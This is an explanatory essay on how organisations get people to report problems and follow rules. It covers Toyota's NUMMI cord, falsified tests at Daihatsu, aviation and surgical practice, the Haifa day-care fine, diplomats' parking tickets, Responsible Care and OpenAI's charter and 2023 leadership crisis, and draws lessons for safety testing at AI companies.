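In 1984 Toyota began running a car factory in California whose workers mostly came from General Motors (GM), where they had a reputation for absence, strikes and poor workmanship. Toyota wanted them to point out problems as soon as they saw them. The workers did so, and within two years the factory was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. GM, Toyota's partner in the venture, tried to repeat the result at another Californian factory and failed. In 2023 investigators found that staff at one of Toyota's Japanese subsidiaries had been falsifying safety tests for decades.

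### The same workers under new managers

GM opened its factory in Fremont, near San Francisco, in 1963 and closed it in 1982. GM and Toyota reopened it in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). GM sold most of the cars, and Toyota ran the factory as a close copy of its Takaoka plant in Japan. Adler's *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (1992), which draws on interviews with managers, workers and union officials, reports that about 85 per cent of the 2,200 production workers NUMMI hired in its first 20 months had worked at GM-Fremont, including the entire union leadership.

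| | GM-Fremont | NUMMI | Takaoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absenteeism | About 25% | 2.5% on average in the first four years | – |
| Grievances | Over 700 unresolved at closure | About 30 filed in the first four years | – |
| Production workers' hours per car, adjusted for product and equipment | 24.2 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| *Consumer Reports* reliability score (higher is better) | 2.6–3.0 | 3.6–3.8 | 3.8–4.0 |

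Other accounts put NUMMI's absenteeism at 2 to 6 per cent, perhaps because only some counted holidays. Even 6 per cent would be about a quarter of the old rate.

The quality figures are harder to interpret because the factory also changed its product. NUMMI's first car was a renamed Toyota Corolla, and Toyota was known for designing cars that were easy to build. Because Takaoka also made the Corolla, comparing the two plants shows that Californian workers could nearly match Japanese ones, but not how much of the improvement on GM-Fremont came from the car's design.

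The improvement at NUMMI lasted, although quality slipped to about the industry average in 1990, when the plant introduced a new model with parts from new suppliers. In 1991 its customers reported 117 problems per 100 cars in the first 90 days, against an industry average of 140.

### How the cord worked

Each worker on the assembly line had a cord within reach, to pull if she found a defect or could not finish a task in time. When she pulled it, her team's tune played over the factory floor, a board lit up, and her team leader came to help. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State's Two Car Plants* (1990), the line stopped unless the worker pulled the cord again within a minute or so. Shook (2010), in *How to Change a Culture*, says the line kept moving to a fixed point and stopped there only if the team leader let it. In both accounts, pulling the cord first called for help, and the line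 stopped only if the help was not enough.

Shook worked for Toyota and helped develop the training for NUMMI. He recalls that some GM colleagues questioned whether it was wise to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it meant to give them "the obligation to stop it" whenever they found a problem. An obligation means that a worker has to justify letting a defect pass, rather than justify stopping the line, much as the nuclear industry's questioning attitude puts the burden of justification on the person who keeps quiet.

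Managers took on an obligation too. Each worker had about a minute to complete her task on one car, and the team leader had to reach her within that minute. Toyota could promise this only because each team had just five to seven workers and a leader with no fixed place on the line.

At a factory near Detroit in 1995, Shook watched a worker fit the wrong part to a car and realise his mistake after the car had moved on. The worker had no cord to pull and no team leader nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have stopped the whole line and brought a supervisor, who would probably have been unfriendly. The worker did nothing, and Shook believes nobody else ever learned of the mistake.

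A worker who expects an angry supervisor has a reason to keep quiet about a defect, as does an army officer whose honest report could damage her career. If pulling the cord brings help and no anger, the worker needs hardly any sense of duty to pull it. The cord may therefore have done as much by making it safe to be honest as by making workers more conscientious.

### What else managers changed

Before NUMMI opened, Toyota brought the plant's future team leaders and their immediate managers to Takaoka to work beside their Japanese counterparts. At the end of each visit, the trainers asked the trainees what they would most like to take home. According to Shook, the answer was always the ability to solve problems without looking for someone to blame. People in Japan asked "why?" five times to find the cause of a fault, while the trainees joked that at home they were used to the "five whos".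 The trainers did, however, loudly call out anyone who kept repeating a mistake.

Toyota also changed who wrote the rules. GM-Fremont had employed 82 industrial engineers to decide how workers should do their jobs. NUMMI had none, and its teams set out each movement themselves, agreeing it with the other shift and neighbouring teams. Workers then had to follow the procedure to the second until they agreed a better one. Adler found the work far more regimented than under GM, yet even the plant's critics generally supported the system. He argues that this is because workers react very differently to procedures written to help people who share the company's aims than to procedures written to control people it distrusts. Tyler's theory of procedural justice leads to a similar prediction, because the workers had a say in the rules that bound them.

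NUMMI offered little money for good conduct. It replaced more than 80 job grades with one for production workers, and it paid no individual bonuses. A worker whose suggestion saved the labour of one person, worth about $50,000 a year to the company, received about $70. Even so, more than 85 per cent of workers were taking part in the suggestion scheme by 1991. The risk of putting a colleague out of work would have deterred many of them, but NUMMI had promised not to lay anyone off unless severe economic conditions threatened the company's survival.

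Poor car sales tested that promise in 1987 and 1988, when the plant ran at less than 60 per cent of capacity. After slowing the line several times, NUMMI had 264 more workers than it needed. It put 100 of them to work preparing a new model and improving the plant, and used the other 164 places to rotate workers through 128 hours of training each. Bob Contreras, who had spent 20 years at the plant under GM, told the Los Angeles Times that he and his colleagues had been sceptical until then, and that the company "made believers out of us".

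Attendance is the exception, because NUMMI enforced it strictly. Three absences within 90 days brought a written warning, whatever the reasons, and a worker who went through this cycle four times lost her job unless a committee accepted extenuating circumstances. The company dismissed more than 80 people this way and publicly displayed everyone's absences, including those of vice-presidents. An empty place on an assembly line is obvious, so the company could detect almost every absence. Strict enforcement could therefore explain much of the fall in absenteeism, NUMMI's most famous statistic. The suggestions and the use of the cord are better evidence of a norm, since a manager cannot easily punish a worker for an idea she keeps to herself or a defect she pretends not to see.

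### Fear and selection at NUMMI

Unemployment could have made the workers cooperative. Two in five of those who lost their jobs at GM-Fremont were still out of work at the end of 1983, and those who found work in other industries took pay cuts averaging about 40 per cent. Carlos Romero, an assembly worker and critic of management, told Adler that "it's still fear tactics that drive this place". George Nano, who led the union's bargaining committee, agreed that the closure had made people more receptive. But he pointed out that many factories had closed without similar improvement, and thought workers would have gone back to their old ways under the old managers.

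NUMMI also chose whom to hire. Applicants for jobs at every level went through three days of tests and interviews, and the company initially rejected 78 per cent of the first 3,200 applicants for production jobs. Shook's claim that NUMMI succeeded with "the exact same workers" is therefore too strong. But selection was less strict than the initial rejection rate implies, because most of those rejected got jobs in later rounds and the union secured places for well-known militants. Former GM-Fremont workers with better prospects elsewhere may not have applied, which would have left NUMMI with a weaker pool.

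Workers also disagreed about how the system affected them. The People's Caucus, a minority group in the union, complained that the pace caused injuries. One worker who placed himself between the two camps said that people worked "more seconds out of every minute than at GM". A norm of exposing problems can make work safer and also help a company get more effort from its workers, and NUMMI's managers wanted both.

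### Why GM could not repeat it at Van Nuys

According to Lean Blog's *Inside the 1987 NUMMI Management Practices Executive Summary* (2026), a GM team wrote a confidential 35-page report in January 1987 that attributed NUMMI's success to trust, learning and problem-solving rather than to particular tools. Four months later GM introduced Toyota's methods, including the teams, cords, lighted boards and chimes, at its plant in Van Nuys, Los Angeles, under the name "team concept". Like NUMMI, Van Nuys had experienced workers, and they belonged to the same union.

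By January 1990 the two plants had little else in common. The Los Angeles Times reported that 17 per cent of workers at Van Nuys were absent on a typical day, compared with 6 per cent at NUMMI. Over 13 months, 85 per cent of NUMMI's cars passed final inspection without repairs, while a leaked GM audit of one month at Van Nuys put the figure there at about 35 per cent.

Problems with the cord arose almost at once. The plant fell 1,500 cars behind schedule, or about two days' work. In September 1987 its manager, Ernest Schaefer, wrote to all 4,000 employees that GM was losing customers because they stopped the line too often. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Team Concept*, he conceded that supervisors and team leaders were telling their teams, "You got to run the line", though he said management did not want this. He also thought a few workers had stopped the line for no reason,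 but that this had been minor and had probably ended.

Schaefer faced a real difficulty. When workers first get permission to report problems, they report the ones that have been there for years, so a sudden rise in stoppages may mean that the system is working, but output falls before quality improves. NUMMI had allowed for this by raising production slowly. It built its first car in December 1984 and took until October 1985 to bring even one shift up to full production. But Van Nuys was trying to meet customer demand while it learned, and GM had just shut the only other factory that made the same cars.

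Training differed too. NUMMI's leaders had spent weeks doing the job in Japan. Workers at Van Nuys had at least seven days in a classroom, where some of the instructors taught group psychology and communication skills. Chris Mathis, a second-shift worker, said that nobody on his team had learned the others' jobs and that at one team meeting the foreman listed ways they could be fired. A welder, Larry Barker, described a supervisor who ran out of panels for one side of a car and spent 20 minutes trying to hammer a panel for the other side into place. A worker who saw that would have found it hard to believe that managers wanted her to stop the line over a loose screw. *Cultural Transformation at NUMMI* similarly says that managers who want a different culture often concentrate on superficial changes.

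Van Nuys also helps to test the idea that fear of unemployment explains the good work at NUMMI. Its workers had good reason to be afraid. GM had threatened to close the plant if they rejected the new system, and they approved it by only 53 to 47 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Team Lost*. GM laid off 400 of them in the summer of 1989. If that fear were enough to produce good work, Van Nuys should have done well.

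But the two groups feared different things. A NUMMI worker could believe that building good cars would keep her job, because the company had kept its promise when sales fell. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that GM had said the new contract alone would not guarantee the Van Nuys plant's future. GM later decided to build the next generation of the plant's cars elsewhere, partly because most of the buyers lived in the east. A Van Nuys worker could pull the cord at every defect for years and still lose her job because of the plant's location.

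The plants differed in too many ways to show how much worse the cars at Van Nuys were because workers stopped pulling the cord. The plants built different cars, and NUMMI had 220 robots to Van Nuys's 24. The union at Van Nuys was also divided over the team concept. Some of the faults there came from the design, such as brake lines so delicate that a worker's wrench often damaged them, and these would recur until an engineer redesigned the part. The evidence on why workers stopped pulling the cord is stronger, since the plant manager confirmed that supervisors had told them to keep the line running.

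### Falsified tests at Daihatsu

If Toyota's norms depended on Japanese culture, they should have worked less well in California than in Japan. The Multinational Monitor (1990) criticised the team system but said it could work without Japanese culture. NUMMI did have to adapt some customs. Toyota's managers usually consult widely before making decisions, and Kan Higashi, NUMMI's president, said it took almost a year to turn this into a process that American managers could use. NUMMI also let floor supervisors help choose their own teams, despite objections from Toyota's personnel managers in Japan, who thought a worker should owe her job to the company and not to her boss.

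Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary in Japan that makes small cars, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision safety tests. An independent committee then examined the rest of its testing. According to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023), the committee found 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines. In some airbag tests, for example, Daihatsu had used a different control unit from the one in the cars it sold. Fortune (2023) reported that the oldest irregularity dated from 1989 and that irregularities became more common from 2014.

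When engineers tested the cars again, nearly all of them met the legal standards. The exception was a model whose doors might not unlock properly after a side collision, and Toyota knew of no accidents connected with any of the irregularities. Like the missile officers at Malmstrom, Daihatsu's staff mostly cheated on tests they could have passed honestly. This made the cheating less dangerous in the short run but easier to continue. Each time staff falsified a result for a sound car, the test would have seemed more like a formality, and eventually they falsified one for a car that might fail.

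Carsifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal* quotes Makoto Kaiami, the lawyer who chaired the committee, as saying that staff were under so much pressure to deliver good results that they could not report problems to their superiors. He compared conditions at Daihatsu to a black box. Toyota partly explained the pressure by saying that it had been taking more models from other manufacturers since 2013, and it regretted that the work might have burdened Daihatsu. The increase in irregularities a year later fits this explanation. But more models also mean more tests, so the number of irregularities could have risen even if staff cheated at the same rate.

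Kanji Nakayama, a member of the committee, blamed the cheating on the lack of a Toyota practice called *genchi genbutsu* ("go and see for yourself"), in which managers visit the place where a problem arises. According to GoAuto, the committee said few Daihatsu executives did this. If he is right, Toyota's norms would have prevented the cheating if Daihatsu, its subsidiary, had adopted them.

Toyota's own record casts doubt on that. Motor1 reports that Toyota later acknowledged management failures at several levels in its own certification work. At Hino, another Toyota affiliate, investigators found that staff had falsified emissions data over 20 years, and they blamed an environment in which engineers felt unable to challenge their superiors, according to the IET, the British engineering institution. A company's norm of exposing problems can apparently be strong on its assembly lines but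 weak in its test departments.

The two kinds of work give people different reasons to speak up. An assembly worker who pulls the cord delays the line by a few minutes, and a team leader comes to help her. A failed certification test can hold up a model that managers have promised to customers, and the engineer who reports it may have nobody to call who can move the launch date. Tests of a new AI model before its release are much more like certification than assembly. Engineers at an AI company could freely report software faults, and be thanked for it, yet still not want to report a failed safety test in the week before a launch.

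Toyota responded to its certification problems by dividing authority. Under its plan, the chief technology officer makes decisions during a vehicle's development, but the chief quality officer has the final say on certification, and a legal supervisor audits the process and reports to the chief risk officer. This resembles SUBSAFE, which separates the programme manager from the people who can stop him. The plan also suggests that Toyota no longer trusted a general culture of candour to protect its tests.

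### Challenging a captain or a surgeon

Airlines faced a similar problem. In some accidents, a junior pilot had noticed that something was wrong but failed to get the captain to act. Airlines now teach crew resource management, which trains junior pilots to challenge captains and captains to ask for and accept challenges. A first officer learns to state the problem, propose a solution, and repeat the warning more firmly if the captain ignores it. Crews rehearse this in simulators so that the words come more easily in an emergency. Like the cord, the method gives a junior person a standard signal and the senior person a duty to respond.

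Confidential incident reporting makes it less risky for pilots to admit a mistake after a flight. In the United States, they can describe what went wrong to NASA, which has no power to discipline them and removes their names before sharing the information. They would have much more reason to hold back if they had to report to their employer or to the agency that can suspend their licences. California requires large AI developers to provide anonymous reporting channels, but these are internal, so an employee who uses one still has to trust the company.

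Neither practice removes the temptation to finish a job that is nearly done. Airlines generally require a crew to abandon a landing and fly round again if the approach is unstable, meaning that the aircraft is still too fast, too high or badly lined up below a certain height. A captain who carries on will usually land safely and on time, so he comes to think the rule is too strict. A first officer who calls for another attempt is in effect saying that a more experienced pilot has misjudged the landing. If attitudes to hierarchy differ between countries, some first officers will also need more courage than others to do what the same training asks of them. It would help them all if crews treated going round again as an ordinary manoeuvre that needs no excuse, as NUMMI treated a pull on the cord.

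Hospitals borrowed the checklist from aviation. A surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and reads out items such as the patient's name, the site of the operation and any allergies. If the team uses the list properly, everyone stops and listens, and a nurse who thinks the surgeon has marked the wrong knee has an obvious chance to say so. In another hospital, a nurse may tick every box alone while the surgeon washes his hands. An administrator who checked only the forms would conclude that both hospitals had adopted the practice.

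The list fits on one page and is easy to copy, but the pause is harder to copy because a senior surgeon has to give up a minute of a crowded schedule and accept a correction from someone junior. An AI company that borrowed the checklist for its network test would have the same trouble. The engineer and her colleague on the security team could sign within seconds, or look at the connections together and ask what has changed since the last run. To find out which they do, a manager would have to watch some of the checks or occasionally plant a fault and see whether anyone finds it.

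### How many people have to move

Toyota put considerable effort into moving its norms to Fremont. It sent 30 to 35 managers and coordinators for three to five years, and 30 to 60 trainers at a time, who changed every three months. The first 450 team and group leaders, nearly one in five of the plant's about 2,500 employees, all trained at Takaoka. A new worker who wondered whether the company really meant her to pull the cord could therefore ask someone who had seen it done.

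GM tried to learn from NUMMI with far fewer people. It lent the plant 16 managers for three years, who then returned to one of the largest companies in the world. It also arranged short tours for other staff and circulated written material. The small number of people was not entirely GM's choice, because the US government had approved the venture on terms that limited how many GM people could work there. But a manager who came back convinced that workers should stop the line would have rejoined colleagues whom GM still judged by how many cars they shipped.

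AI companies often acquire norms by hiring, so the number of people they hire together matters. A respected safety engineer who joins a laboratory alone from an airline or a nuclear plant is in much the same position as one of those returning managers. She may keep her own standards, but the experiments on peer influence suggest that conditional followers around her will be guided by what most of the team does. If the laboratory instead hires a group, puts them in charge of a team and lets that team release its models late, newcomers will see the norm being followed before they have to decide whether to trust it.

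Groups can bring bad habits with them in the same way. A company that buys another may acquire a whole team that has learned together that nobody reads the forms. The team outnumbers any manager sent to correct it, and its members can show their new colleagues how much time the shortcut saves. GM-Fremont's workers brought many years of such experience to NUMMI, but they joined gradually, under leaders who had already learned a different way of working, and the factory could run slowly at first. A laboratory that absorbs a rival's staff while racing to release a model would have none of those advantages.

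## What happened when penalties were added or left out

NUMMI's managers punished absence but relied on workers to report defects without any penalty for silence. If *D*, the inner discomfort of breaking a rule, stays the same, adding a penalty to the left side of *pF* + *D* > *G* can only increase compliance. But studies of parents, diplomats and chemical companies suggest that *D* sometimes changes when the penalty does, and that leaving penalties out also causes problems.

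### A fine for late parents in Haifa

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in one part of Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and their contracts with parents did not mention lateness. If a parent came late, a teacher waited with the child. Parents rarely came after half past four.

For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late collections. Then six randomly chosen centres put up a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four changed nothing. After 12 weeks the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

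| Late collections per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The six centres had about 34 children each, so roughly one pickup in 21 was late before the fine and one in nine after it ended. Most parents still came on time, but lateness had more than doubled. The fine was small but not trivial, given that a babysitter in the city earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Late parents were practically certain to be noticed, because a teacher was waiting with the child.

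The usual explanation is crowding out. A late parent used to feel guilty about taking advantage of a teacher's kindness, but the fine let her see the extra half hour as childcare she was buying at a reasonable price. Suppose that half hour is worth 20 shekels to her and her guilt is equivalent to losing 25, so she comes on time. If a 10-shekel fine reduces her guilt to the equivalent of 5, being late costs her the equivalent of only 15 shekels, so she stays at work. A fine makes a person less likely to comply only if it reduces her guilt by more than it costs her, which is much more likely with a small fine than a large one.

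Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that does not involve guilt. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents could not rule out that the owner would expel a child whose parents were late too often. The 10-shekel fine suggested that she would do nothing worse. Parents tested this over three or four weeks, found it was true, and came late more often. On this account, the fine lowered the penalty parents expected, and *D* need not have changed.

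The second explanation accounts more easily for what happened after the fine ended, because parents still knew that the owner was lenient. The guilt explanation requires a further assumption, that people keep treating a service as something they can buy even when its price drops to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that they could not rule out either explanation. In *Is a Fine Still a Price*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues call the crowding-out account "intuitively powerful" and note that the study has more than 2,000 citations, but it may not be an example of crowding out.

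Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini gives some support to crowding out. They paid people 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test and promised some of them a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered only a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than everyone else, including those offered no bonus. Fear of an unknown punishment cannot explain that result. But the experiment concerned effort and rewards, so it is only indirect evidence about rules and penalties.

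Crowding out can occur only where people already have an inner motive to comply. It is most likely when the penalty is too small to deter them by itself and looks like a fee for permission. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They mention that many American day-care centres announce large fees at the start of the year and seem to have few late parents.

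A French city later fined parents for lateness at its municipal day-care centres, but did not get the same result as Haifa. The city had included parents in a working group and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore had less reason to see the fine as a price, or as the worst that could happen. We cannot tell from one city which of these features mattered.

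An AI company could easily repeat the Haifa mistake. If it takes $200 off an engineer's bonus for each missing signature, she learns that she can skip one for $200, which is cheap on the day of a deadline. The company would do better to suspend her permission to run tests until she and her manager have explained the breach, since she cannot pay to avoid a suspension.

### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

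Until late 2002, New York could issue parking tickets to diplomats but could not make them pay. Diplomats at the United Nations ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets in about five years, with fines of over $18 million. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries who did similar work in the same part of the city. All of them could be caught, but the penalty was zero, so differences in how they parked should mostly reflect differences in *D*.

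Egypt's diplomats averaged 141 unpaid tickets each per year, Nigeria's 59 and Italy's 15. Diplomats from Norway, Sweden and Canada had none. After allowing for the size of each country's mission, Fisman and Miguel estimate that moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's is associated with about 80 per cent fewer violations. National income does not explain the pattern, which also holds for tickets issued late at night and far from the UN, when few diplomats were likely to be working.

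Corruption at home is still a poor guide to how many violations a particular country's diplomats had. Kuwait had the most, 249 per diplomat, although surveys rated it less corrupt than average. Colombia was rated poorly but had none. Before Fisman and Miguel allowed for other factors, the correlation between corruption and violations was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match.

Fear of their own foreign ministry is unlikely to be the main reason Norwegian diplomats parked legally, though the evidence does not exclude it. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, nearly all on the general problem. Governments did not seem to call diplomats home early for collecting tickets, and a former city official said that missions had rarely, if ever, punished their staff. Even if some diplomats did fear their superiors, the tickets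 would still reflect what officials in their country tolerate.

In autumn 2002 the US State Department let New York City take diplomatic plates away from cars with several unpaid tickets, and the city made an example of 30 countries. Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98 per cent. Egypt's annual average per diplomat dropped from 141 to 0.33 and Kuwait's from 249 to 0.15. Fisman and Miguel found that total violations, including paid tickets, also fell by well over 90 per cent, so diplomats paying their tickets instead of parking legally cannot explain most of the drop.

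Diplomats from Norway, Sweden and Canada still had no unpaid tickets after the new penalty, so it did not visibly crowd out good conduct. Losing one's plates is a serious inconvenience and does not look like a fee for parking. Most of the worst offenders also had little guilt for a penalty to weaken. Violations fell sharply overall, but diplomats from more corrupt countries still had proportionally more than others.

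Individual diplomats tended to collect more tickets the longer they stayed in New York. Tickets rose fastest, proportionally, among those from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level, and nearly all of that rise came before the 2002 crackdown. Fisman and Miguel suggest that newcomers gradually learned, from experience or from colleagues, that nothing would happen to them. The difference between countries is less certain than the general increase, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record. If the difference is real, people who arrive with a strong norm can lose some of it when nobody enforces the rule.

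### Reporting the better of two rolls

In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz tested honesty without even the ticketing that diplomats knew about. They asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to sit in a cubicle, roll a die twice inside a cup where nobody else could see it, and report the first roll. A student earned one unit of money for reporting a one, two for a two, and so on up to five, but nothing for a six.

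The researchers could tell how honest a group was from its average claim, but not whether any one student had lied. Honest students would claim 2.5 units on average, and students who cared only about money would all claim 5. If everyone reported the higher of their two rolls, the average would be 3.47. This lie is easy to excuse because the student did roll that number.

Students in countries with relatively little corruption, tax evasion and political fraud claimed 3.17 units on average, and students in the other countries claimed 3.53. Gächter and Schulz estimate from the number of sixes, which nobody had a reason to invent, that about 49 per cent of students in the average country were fully honest. That share was lower in countries where people broke rules more often. The share who claimed the maximum whatever they rolled averaged about 16 per cent and was unrelated to how often people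 in the country broke rules. Widespread rule-breaking thus seems to go with more people overstating their roll without claiming the maximum.

The estimates for individual countries, which range from 4 to 87 per cent of students being fully honest, are less reliable than the general pattern. With about 112 students per country, one more student reporting a six raises the estimate by around 5 percentage points. The students were too young to have caused their countries' corruption, which Gächter and Schulz had measured at least eight years earlier, but other differences between countries could have affected both corruption and the students' honesty.

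The common lie in this experiment is much like running a safety test twice and reporting the better result. An engineer who does this will find it easier to excuse than inventing a result, because the result she reports is real. A company that looks only for invented results will miss it.

### A code of conduct without sanctions

Companies can also follow, or promise to follow, norms that nobody enforces. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones.

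The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, responded in 1989 with a code called Responsible Care and required its members to adopt it. It had about 180 member companies by the late 1990s. The code had begun in Canada, where the industry described it as "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking", according to *Voluntary Codes*. National associations now run versions of it in nearly 70 economies (ICCA, *Responsible Care*).

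The American code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. It required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet that requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote.

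King and Lenox tested the code on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, using emissions the plants reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount expected from a plant of its size and product. They found no evidence that members of Responsible Care improved faster than other companies. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox's research suggested that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

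Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join. King and Lenox explain this as a "smoke screen". Before the code, each company responded to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once a careless company could display the same commitment as a careful one, outsiders found it harder to tell them apart.

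Suppose that bad publicity and legal trouble cost a company with a dirty plant $3 million a year, and that membership cuts this to $1 million but adds $200,000 in paperwork. By joining, the company gains $1.8 million a year without cutting any emissions. It also has less reason to clean up, because ending the trouble would now save it only $1 million a year instead of $3 million. A clean-up costing $2 million a year would have been worth paying for before the company joined, but no longer is.

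Economists call the first effect adverse selection (the worst performers have the most reason to join) and the second moral hazard (members make less effort because nobody checks). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, since a company can enjoy the industry's better reputation while leaving the work to others. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) also found that collective action problems weakened the code in Australia.

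The main objection to King and Lenox's result is that companies chose whether to join the code. A company that expected trouble with its emissions may have joined for that reason, and would then have improved slowly with or without the code. King and Lenox accounted for differences between companies that stayed the same over time, but not for a problem a company could foresee. Their comparison would also miss any benefit that spread to non-members, for example when members trained their suppliers. The code also covered emergencies and worker safety, not just emissions.

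Given these objections, the code may have done some good, but they don't explain why it worked so much less well than its founders hoped. The association also relied on shame, which seems to have helped at INPO, and held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could put pressure on the others. But companies can shame poor performers only if they know who they are. INPO's inspectors see each plant for themselves, whereas the chemical companies mostly had one another's word. According to King and Lenox, INPO also twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

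King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. He writes that a government report said his work with Lenox had helped improve Responsible Care, which had no third-party certification before 2002. AI companies' voluntary pledges have the same weakness when nobody outside the company checks compliance.

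### When a penalty replaces, weakens or supports a norm

| Case | Strength of the norm | Size of the penalty | Chance of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-care centres in Haifa | Fairly strong: about 95% of collections on time | 10 shekels | Almost certain | Lateness doubled and stayed high |
| UN diplomats before the 2002 crackdown | Varied greatly with home country | None in practice | Real, but unmeasured | From 0 to 249 unpaid tickets per diplomat a year |
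| UN diplomats after it | Still varied with home country | Loss of diplomatic plates | Real, but unmeasured | Unpaid tickets fell by over 98% |
| Die-rolling in 23 countries | Moderate: about half fully honest | None | None | Many students bent the truth; few claimed the maximum regardless |
| Responsible Care | Strong on paper, unclear in practice | Expulsion, never used by the time of the study | Low, since members assessed themselves | Members improved no faster than others |

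A penalty can replace a norm when the authorities can see a breach and the penalty outweighs the benefit of the breach. Kuwait's diplomats did not need to become more conscientious to stop parking illegally. An AI company could rely on penalties to stop staff from starting tests without a signature, because a computer can record when they do, but not to stop them from signing carelessly, because a careless signature leaves the same record as a careful one.

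The Haifa fine was close to the worst combination, because it was large enough to change what lateness meant to parents but too small to deter them. Small penalties are not always harmful, since a weak penalty in the traffic-light experiments had almost no benefit for compliance but did not visibly reduce it. They seem most dangerous where people had complied out of consideration for someone or fear of an unspecified punishment, and the penalty gives them a figure to weigh against their convenience.

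Penalties can also protect a norm that people already hold. Diplomats from the least corrupt countries parked illegally more often as they saw that nobody enforced the rules, and this drift largely stopped after enforcement began in 2002. As with codes of ethics, punishing the worst offenders also reassures people who comply only while they think others do. Likewise, a careful chemical company had less reason to spend money on the industry's reputation when careless members could share that reputation by completing some paperwork.

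California can fine AI companies for breaking their own published safety policies, a penalty that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked. But a company that writes its own rules can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. If it promises to "evaluate" a model for dangerous abilities without stating which tests it will run or what result would stop the release, it can keep the promise with little effort, just as a chemical company could reduce its waste by using less office paper.

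## OpenAI's safety rules and working culture, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In 2018 it published a charter that put a duty to humanity first. Its staff have since had to weigh that duty against the need to meet release dates and their loyalty to the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The 2018 charter

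OpenAI's stated mission in the charter was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another party's interests before their own. OpenAI expected to need a great deal of money, but promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and investors that could interfere with this duty.

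The most demanding promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project had similar values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The duty to humanity is harder to check, because an executive can cite it to justify either releasing a model early, so that humanity benefits sooner, or delaying it for more testing. The duty gives engineers a motive to follow safety rules but does not specify which rules to follow.

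Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that "safely" had disappeared from OpenAI's mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025. OpenAI had previously said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Gioino (2026) linked the change to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, which put investors with a share of the profits on its board. The deletion is weaker evidence of a reduced commitment to safety than it seems, because the new statement nearly repeats the mission statement in the 2018 charter, which also lacked the word "safely", although the charter promised safety elsewhere.

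OpenAI published a new set of principles in April 2026. According to index.vn, they contain fewer commitments for OpenAI itself and more suggestions for the whole industry. Demystify's blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* adds that they leave out the sentence on fiduciary duty and the promise to stop competing. However, the campaign group Not For Private Gain lists that promise among the terms that survived the restructuring, so OpenAI may still be bound by it.

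### The staff revolt of November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business and could dismiss Altman. The board had learned that he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article based on more than 90 interviews. One issue was a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told three board members that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

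The board dismissed Altman in November. Most of the staff then threatened to leave unless he returned, and within days he was chief executive again.

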